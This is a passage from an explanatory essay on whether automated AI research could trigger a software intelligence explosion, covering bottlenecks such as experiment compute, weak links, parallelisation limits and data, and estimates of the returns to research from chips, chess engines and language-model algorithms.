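The competing blocs reach human-level AI first because they put in more effort, but the open group reaches superintelligence first, despite having the least research effort and a longer delay than the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose the strengths of all these links for illustration, so the comparison is not evidence that openness would speed up real AI development by this amount.

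The model probably overstates the effect of sharing, because in it each laboratory's research gets harder only as its own capability rises. Laboratories search for many of the same ideas, and once one has published a discovery, the others can no longer make it. Some of a rival's apparent help would therefore replace progress that a laboratory was about to make anyway. Even so, a company could be misled if it measured only how its own improvements helped its own research. In the three-laboratory example, the company would get 0.6 and conclude that the loop was fading.

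## Checking for bottlenecks

The thresholds so far assume that elasticities stay constant as the technology improves, but the elasticities may change if one input is scarce. Suppose AI agents start designing a laboratory's experiments ten times as fast, but the experiments still have to run on the same chips. Some of the extra ideas help, because the laboratory can pick the best ones, but most of them wait in a queue. Another tenfold speedup in design would mainly lengthen the queue. A modeller who measured the loop before the queue formed might find an E above 1 and wrongly predict an explosion.

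Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold AI research back in this way: human labour, data, experiment compute, training compute, and compute for running AI researchers.

### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. (The letter has nothing to do here with the S-shaped curves or with Burtsev's σ.) If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which with equal weights is

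F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, and L is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then raises cognitive labour tenfold while compute for experiments stays fixed. Research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 if σ = 0.5, to √10 = 3.2 if σ = 1, and to 4.3 if σ = 2. The table also gives the total elasticity E for a fully automated loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. When labour was the only input, E for this loop was 1.1.

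| σ | Effort after 10 times the labour | Effort after 100 times the labour | Highest possible effort | E at the start | E after 10 times the labour | E after 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

With σ = 0.5, research effort cannot more than double, however much AI labour the laboratory has. With σ = 2, the loop gets stronger as it runs and crosses the threshold once labour has risen 25-fold. All three loops look identical at the start, so measuring E today can mislead us in either direction.

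Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be high. It is 16 times the starting level with σ = 0.8 and 512 times with σ = 0.9. A bottleneck that rules out a singularity could therefore still allow a very large speed-up. The ceiling doubles if the laboratory doubles its compute for experiments.

### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. They looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

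In the first specification, K is the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be easy to substitute for each other.

In the second, K is the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Each experiment therefore gets more expensive as models grow. The cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards staff. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

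The two estimates have opposite implications for a software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ > β, the same condition as without bottlenecks. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that proportional improvements get easier to find as the technology advances. With a negative β, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

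They regard the matter as unsettled. The first specification has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it did. The second relies heavily on a guess, because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

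The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used another method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of 1. I would put little weight on either number.

It may be more useful to ask how small an experiment can be and still predict what happens in a large model. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. That fixed advantage wouldn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips.

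### Weak links

The scarce input could also be the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for analysis and one for interviews. If AI makes the analysis 100 times as fast, the report takes 1.09 hours, and the interviews account for 92% of that time. Even infinitely fast analysis could only make the whole job ten times as fast. Activities that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost, which economists call the Baumol effect.

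In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a growth model in which AI gradually takes over tasks in both goods production and research. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle lead to a singularity by replacing people in generating ideas, but that growth remains bounded by the sectors that are hard to improve. They therefore emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

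In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar model to the history of the US economy. They find that, on any given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar by the two economists, automation explains around half of past growth. A key assumption in this accounting is that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

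"Weak links" are tasks that hold the rest back, which in the model means a σ below 1. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If software makes up 2% of the economy and σ is 0.5, infinite software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

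The forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an early draft in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones considers. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

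The historical evidence for weak links is good, but it comes from machines that each took over a narrow range of tasks. We can't infer from it how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

### When automation outruns the bottleneck

Davidson and colleagues reply that a singularity is still possible with weak links if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that is for AI research.

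Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do. As α rises, the human researchers concentrate on the tasks that remain, so each of those gets more attention. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks raises this ceiling to four times what the researchers could do alone. Automating 90% raises it to 100 times, and automating 99% to 10,000 times.

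The human-only share therefore has to shrink quickly enough for the ceiling to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If each 1% rise in A shrinks that share by μ%, the condition is

λμ > (1 − σ)β

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, each doubling of A has to shrink the human-only share by more than about 25%, for example from 40% of the tasks to less than 30%. If σ were 0, the share would have to shrink by more than 44%.

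This condition isn't sufficient on its own, because AI also has to get more efficient. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 4,000. Total research effort can't exceed 5,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Once AI can do 80% of the tasks, learning to do more adds nothing, because the same compute has to cover more work. So Tadepalli also requires the original condition for a loop without bottlenecks, applied to the efficiency of running AI models.

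Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly the human-only share is shrinking. Each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human-only work on METR's tasks. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1, and gets about 3.5 for automating tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations.

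This suggests that the remaining human tasks may not be the main bottleneck. But the estimate assumes that how long a task takes a person determines how hard it is for AI. Choosing a research direction might take a good researcher an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can do a month's worth of programming. The model also assumes that the human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero. If 5% of the tasks stayed human permanently, research effort could never exceed 400 times its starting level with σ = 0.5, or 20 times with σ = 0. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments and training, which could be a tighter bottleneck than the remaining human tasks.

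The hard part of arguing that weak links will delay the gains for decades is explaining why the last tasks would take so long to automate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that such a delay requires some tasks to be easy enough to automate early and others to need many orders of magnitude more resources. Automating these last tasks also removes the final bottlenecks.

### How many researchers can work at once

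Even if AI can do every task, a laboratory may not be able to use a million new researchers. Jones's equation allows for duplicated work through λ. With λ = 0.6, a thousand times as much research effort makes progress 63 times as fast. But under this equation, enough researchers could still achieve any rate of progress.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test some changes before they can start on others. Trammell therefore adds a stock of "parallelisation technology", meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI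 agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the amount of research labour and the amount that this technology can absorb.

The limit has two main causes. Many experiments have steps that must happen in order, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't make any one experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems have some advantages here, since a new copy starts with everything the original knew and can read any experiment log. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

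The outcome depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research labour, the usual results hold.
- If it improves somewhat more slowly, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Jones's notation, suppose that each 1% rise in A raises the amount of labour a laboratory can use by p%. Once this limit binds, E is 1 + λp − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a p of 1 gives our usual E of 1.1. If p is 0.9 instead, E falls to 1.04, and a singularity that would have been 20 years away is 50 years away. If p is below about 0.83, the growth rate declines over time.

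Nobody has measured p. Trammell thinks research labour has usually been scarcer than parallelisation technology, in which case past growth rates contain little information about p. He still expects automation to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is incomplete.

Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result fits Trammell's argument, but the agents may have run out of improvements they could find. The agents' curve also comes from a single run.

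### Algorithms that need larger training runs

So far, a better algorithm has always made models more capable, even on the same chips. This isn't true in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T, the amount of training compute.

This is like deleting an arrow from the loop. The stronger version of our three-node diagram had an E of 1.08, of which 0.78 came through capability. If better algorithms stopped raising capability, only the direct effect of old ideas on new ones would remain, and E would fall to 0.3.

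Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that together these explained less than a tenfold gain.

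The largest innovation was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its benefit grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the amounts of compute used in 2023 and estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs, reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7.

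Together, they could account for a roughly 3,360-fold gain. These two innovations supplied 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally. Much of the gain that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

The experiments support the direction of this effect much better than its size. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, so the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating the trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. The study also ends in 2023, before AI companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

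Its most awkward result for modellers is that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year if we compare a series of ever larger modern models with LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all if we compare the same models with ordinary transformers. Someone who used the 63% figure in a model with fixed training compute would predict gains that wouldn't occur.

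The main reply is that researchers with a fixed compute budget might find different algorithms. Academic laboratories already look, to some extent, for algorithms that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but it makes the historical rate of progress a poor guide to what researchers would find. Ideas that help only in large runs are also hard to spot in small tests, so a shortage of compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

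### Data

Data can stop the loop in the same way. Suppose C = min(A × T, D), where D is the amount of useful training data. Once A × T reaches D, better algorithms don't increase C until somebody finds more data.

But better algorithms may also learn more from each example. The formula would then be closer to C = A × min(T, D), and better algorithms would keep raising capability even if data were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides. Ho, Besiroglu and others argue that most algorithmic progress has come from learning more from each example, so data needn't become a bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what we call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

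If Millidge is right, the kind of data matters. Filtering bad text out of a training set seems to be a one-off gain, since a company can't remove the same text twice. Tasks for reinforcement learning are more promising, because AI systems could help design new ones. The loop would then need an extra arrow from capability to data. This effect would probably be strongest for tasks with answers a computer can check, and much weaker where the data has to come from people or slow physical experiments.

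### Growth spurts

A bottleneck may also lie inside the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and that their compute costs add up. Overall efficiency is then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 2, A is 1. Now suppose that AI is good at improving the second process but can't help with the first. When A₂ has risen tenfold to 20, A has risen only to 1.8, and it can never pass 2. These are the same numbers as in the CES example with σ = 0.5, because the formula is the same.

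Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress can accelerate while the second process still accounts for much of the cost, then stall as the first comes to account for most of it. Progress can resume if AI becomes able to improve the first process too. A low ceiling on the second process has a similar effect.

They expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with new architectures, which require expensive experiments. This would be a serious limitation if the future resembled the past. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a single change of architecture, from LSTMs to transformers, accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

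### Losses in every round

Most real bottlenecks are less tidy than these formulas. People have to check AI-written code because some of it is wrong, and some improvements that work in a test fail in the next model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" is a good name for a loop that loses part of its gains this way.

Whether such losses stop the loop depends on how they grow. Suppose that a laboratory always wastes half of what its AI researchers produce. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, progress is initially about a third slower, and the singularity in our usual example moves from 20 years away to 30. But E is still 1.1, because doubling the AI labour still doubles the useful part. Losing a constant share of output, even a large one, therefore only delays acceleration, and this is the best answer to an argument from friction.

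The argument works if the losses get worse as AI labour grows. For instance, people might have to review a growing amount of AI-written code, so that each 1% rise in AI labour adds only 0.8% to useful research. E would then be 0.98, and growth would fade. To show this, we would need to know whether the share of wasted work is rising, which a list of frictions doesn't tell us.

### Which input binds?

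Each bottleneck should leave different traces in a laboratory's records:

| Scarce input | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Good proposals wait longer for chips, and extra AI labour adds less and less |
| Human labour | People spend more of their time on a few tasks, and projects wait for them |
| Parallelisation technology | Extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, even when chips are available |
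| Training compute | New algorithms help large runs much more than small ones |
| Data | A better algorithm stops helping until the training data improves |
| One of two necessary algorithms | Its share of the total compute cost rises |

Spending provides a more general test. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. If the laboratory doesn't minimise its costs, its spending at least shows how valuable it believes each input is.

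The change in the share over time is more informative than its current level. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour would reduce its share from 50% to 9%, because experiments would become the scarce input. With σ = 2, its share would rise to 76%. So if AI labour gets much cheaper and laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on it, something else is probably limiting their progress.

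There is little public evidence on this, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is weak evidence that AI labour had not yet run into a severe shortage of compute for experiments. OpenAI's models had also become able to do more kinds of work over those months, which would raise the share even if σ were well below 1. And a 100-fold rise could be from 0.1% of research compute to 10%, which would leave most of the compute free for experiments.

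## Estimating the returns to research

If AI does all the research and there are no bottlenecks, progress accelerates when r is above 1, where r is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research doubles. We can't observe r directly, but we can estimate it roughly from two growth rates.

### The growth-ratio method

Let R be total research effort, which includes compute for experiments as well as people. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of the technology:

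g_A = δR^λ A^(−β)

So g_A rises by λ% when effort rises by 1%, and falls by β% when A rises by 1%. If effort grows at the rate g_R, then g_A itself changes at the proportional rate

λg_R − βg_A

On a balanced growth path g_A is constant, so this expression is zero. That means λg_R = βg_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI with round numbers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so g_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and r = 1.10/1.10 = 1, which is the threshold.

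The logarithms matter because yearly gains compound. If efficiency rose tenfold and effort threefold each year, r would be ln 10/ln 3 = 2.1. Dividing the percentage increases, 900% and 200%, would wrongly give 4.5.

### Measuring progress and effort

The method is simple, but both growth rates are hard to measure. Economists usually measure an economy's technology by its total factor productivity, the part of output that labour, machines and education don't explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use China to show how uncertain this measure can be. One estimate is that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, but another dataset implies growth of around zero because its figure for China's 1978 output is higher. For the same research effort, r would be well above zero on the first estimate and about zero on the second.

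For effort, we have to combine inputs that grow at different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending, which again stands in for its elasticity. They cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite a finding that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If we take staff growth as 2.5-fold and give compute the other two thirds, then

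g_R = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 = 1.10

This is again a tripling every year. But the shares are little more than guesses, since the companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets. The total number of chips in the world is also a poor substitute for the number that researchers use for experiments.

Another way to measure growth in research effort is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total spending. Suppose a laboratory doubles its budget while compute gets 30% cheaper and wages rise by 10%. With the same shares, the average price of its inputs falls by about 19%, so double the money buys almost 2.5 times the research effort. No standard price index exists for AI research, and an index of wages alone would miss the falling price of compute. Spending can also overstate effort if the extra researchers a field attracts are less productive than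 those already in it.

Research also takes time to produce results. If effort has always grown at the same rate, this lag doesn't change the ratio r. But suppose a company used to double its effort every year and has just started to triple it. If efficiency triples this year and research takes a year to produce results, we should compare this year's tripling of efficiency with last year's doubling of effort. That gives r = ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.6 instead of 1.

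### Chips and the whole economy

The best-known measurements of research returns come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For computer chips, they found that the research effort needed for each doubling of transistor numbers rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7.4% a year. Transistor numbers grew by about 35% a year, so r is 35/7.4, or nearly 5.

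For the whole US economy, r is far lower. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues use a slightly different calculation and estimate about 0.32.

Each doubling of chip performance took about 16% more research than the one before, whereas each doubling of US productivity would take almost nine times as much as the one before. An automated loop with the returns of chip research would run away, while one with the returns of the whole economy would fade quickly. We therefore need estimates from fields that resemble AI research.

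### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of fitting Jones's equation:

- The growth ratio needs only two average growth rates.
- Linear regression uses the logarithm of the equation, log g_A = log δ − β log A + λ log R, and can estimate λ and β separately. It fails if A ever stops rising, because the logarithm of zero growth is undefined.
- Maximum likelihood adds random ups and downs to the equation, then finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. It works best with plenty of data.
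- Bayesian inference starts with a wide range of plausible parameters and narrows it with whatever data exist.

Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and converted Elo points into efficiency by treating a gain of about 100 points as equivalent to running the old version on a computer twice as fast. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform.

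The maximum-likelihood fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the growth ratio gives an estimate of 2.4, which is above 1 and almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate.

For four other kinds of software, they knew little more than how much efficiency had improved over a period of years. They counted the authors who published on each subject and used Bayesian inference to estimate the returns.

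| Field | Growth ratio | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is above 0 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

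The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals. They are wide, but before seeing any data Erdil and colleagues allowed r to be anywhere from about 0.03 to 37.5, so even a single observation narrowed the range considerably. The true uncertainty is greater, because the intervals assume that Jones's equation is correct and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort.

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and these programs have little in common with modern AI. Computer vision is much closer to modern AI, and its r is probably above 1, though we can't be confident. The Stockfish estimate uses the best data, but it measures the returns to running more tests, which might not match the returns to adding more researchers.

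### Estimates for AI software

In Forethought's 2025 report on a software explosion, Eth and Davidson start from these results and put most weight on the 1.4 for computer vision. They also make a rough estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms in general, because the median algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

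Eth and Davidson then adjust for what estimates based on training efficiency leave out. Including better prompts and scaffolds, as well as methods that let a model run faster, might as much as double r. The estimates also miss much of the value of new capabilities, and including it might double r again. After these adjustments, they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

Finally, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because a software-only explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers got more compute for experiments every year and could make the easy improvements at each new scale of training. Automated researchers with fixed compute would have neither advantage.

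The reasons for the adjustments are good, but their sizes are mostly matters of judgement. Small changes to those sizes would move the middle of the final range from one side of 1 to the other. Forethought's estimate is therefore better evidence that a software explosion is possible than that it is likely.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind such estimates are less reliable than most people realise. The fits for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability that r is above 1, but all also allow values below 1. They also criticise both ways of counting effort. Counting the papers in a field leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, and counting a company's staff and chips leaves out the outside research it uses. They conclude that experiments would help more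 than further work on the same historical data.

### How fast AI algorithms improve

For language models, the usual estimate of g_A comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024), which found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. If research effort tripled every year, that uncertainty alone would allow any r from 0.5 to 1.5. The paper also found that better algorithms contributed less to progress over those years than growth in compute did.

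Some later figures are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also quotes a calculation of about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of openly available models. These figures are weaker support for the estimate than their closeness suggests, because prices and training compute measure different things.

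Some more recent estimates are much higher and others much lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.5-fold a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and tenfold from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Both estimates cover every stage of making a model, including post-training. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper on comparing benchmarks, which is the basis for the ECI, gives about sixfold for overall capability.

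MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16-fold to 60-fold. It tracks the least training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach each level of capability. This fits the definition of algorithmic efficiency, but it mostly measures how little compute developers need to match what someone else has already done. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, which a company at the frontier can't do.

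At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed. Earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found that progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise those results as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

Here is what each rate would imply for r if research effort tripled every year:

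| Source | What improves | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small runs | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest runs | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All stages | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across benchmarks | 6× | 1.6 |
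| Epoch AI | All stages | 10× | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up, with post-training | 16–60× | 2.5–3.7 |

The move from threefold to tenfold raises r from 1 to about 2.1. If AI did all the research, with labour as the only input and β = 0.5, the total elasticity E would rise from 1 to 1.55. Each doubling of the technology would then take about a third less time than the one before, whereas with E = 1 the technology would grow at a constant rate.

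But we shouldn't just put the tenfold figure into the old fraction, because it includes post-training. The measure of effort should then also include the people, compute and data that companies devote to post-training, which may have grown faster than the rest. The figures for efficiency and effort should also cover the same years. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threefold growth in effort partly because their figure for efficiency dates from 2024. If effort has recently grown fivefold a year, r is ln 10/ln 5 = 1.4, and if it has grown tenfold, r is still 1.

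The newest efficiency estimates are based on the weakest data, because there is little public information about the training compute of models released since 2024.

### Separating people from compute

The estimates for computer vision measure research effort by the number of researchers, but the compute available for experiments was growing too. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and their compute quadruples. If we count only researchers, r = ln 3/ln 2 = 1.6, but this attributes the effect of the extra compute to the researchers. If researchers and compute matter equally, effort has grown by a factor of √(2 × 4) = 2.8, and r is only 1.06.

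Even if we count both inputs correctly, we still can't infer what would happen with fixed compute. If labour's share of research spending stays constant (an elasticity of substitution of 1), AI labour contributes only that share of the returns. With an r of 2.1 and a labour share of one third, the loop's strength is 0.7, so growth fades. With a labour share of one half, it is 1.05, just above the threshold of 1. The share matters as much as the disputed rate of progress, and laboratories could report it fairly easily.

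### Choosing a measure of effort

Even if we ignore compute, it is often unclear whose work to count. For a chess engine, we could count only the few people who develop the leading programs, or everyone who does research on computer games. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r.

Bloom and colleagues abandoned several case studies for this reason. They wanted to include the price of light, for which good historical data exist, but better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and they couldn't measure all the research behind these improvements. Guzey and others (2021) argued that the chip result depends heavily on the choice of effort measure, a criticism that Erdil and colleagues take seriously.

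For AI, a seemingly small disagreement about how fast research effort is growing can change the estimate of r considerably. Estimates of staff growth alone range from twofold to threefold a year. If efficiency triples each year and staff are the only input, r would be 1.6 with staff doubling and 1 with staff tripling.

### When everything rises together

The effect of research effort would be easier to measure if effort rose in some years and fell in others, but effort and technology usually both rise smoothly. Their correlation in the US productivity data is 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

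The resulting estimates are imprecise. Erdil and colleagues get 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. They cannot reject a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect on productivity growth (p = 0.13). These figures give little support for the belief that research raises productivity, though they don't show that research is useless, so that belief has to come from outside the data. The Stockfish data give stronger evidence against a λ of zero (p = 0.004) because testing and engine strength didn't move together so closely.

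If we assume that λ is positive, the growth ratio still gives a reasonable value of r from such data. But it can't separate λ from β, and we need both to calculate E.

Research may also be a response to progress, because companies hire more researchers when a field looks promising. To correct for this, we would need something that affected progress only by changing the amount of research, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't find one.

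An experiment would solve both problems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but the questions would at least separate two inputs that have always grown together.

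### Off the balanced path

The growth ratio is exact only when g_A is constant. Otherwise, the earlier expression for how g_A changes gives

g_A/g_R = r − (growth rate of g_A)/(βg_R)

When progress is slowing down, the ratio overstates r. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2, and effort that grows by 10% a year leads to steady progress of 12% a year. A young technology might still be improving by 30% a year while its growth rate falls towards 12%. The ratio would then be 3, which is 2.5 times the true value.

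Something like this may have happened with Stockfish. With the fitted parameters, steady growth would be about 19% a year, below the measured 55%. In the model, growth that started at 55% would close half of the gap in about three years, but the rest would close more slowly. Growth would still be about 25% a year after 11 years, the length of the data. The average was also raised by a sudden improvement in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. AI research should approach steady growth faster because its inputs grow faster. With effort tripling every year and λ = 0.5, even a small gap would halve in about 15 months.

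That helps only while effort grows at a steady rate. If AI labour raised the growth of effort from threefold to tenfold a year, efficiency would at first still triple each year, and the ratio would drop from 1 to about 0.5 even though the true returns hadn't changed. The method could therefore be most misleading when the loop is getting stronger.

The true returns might also change. Cunningham and colleagues assume that human and AI researchers contribute to a single total in the same way, which lets them apply the history of human research to AI. If copies of one model duplicated more of each other's work, λ might fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and with β = 0.5, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. If they coordinated better than people do, r could rise. Eth and Davidson point out that, whatever r has been so far, it must fall to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can run. We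 can't infer from an average over past decades how soon that decline would begin.

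## Estimating how much AI adds to AI research now

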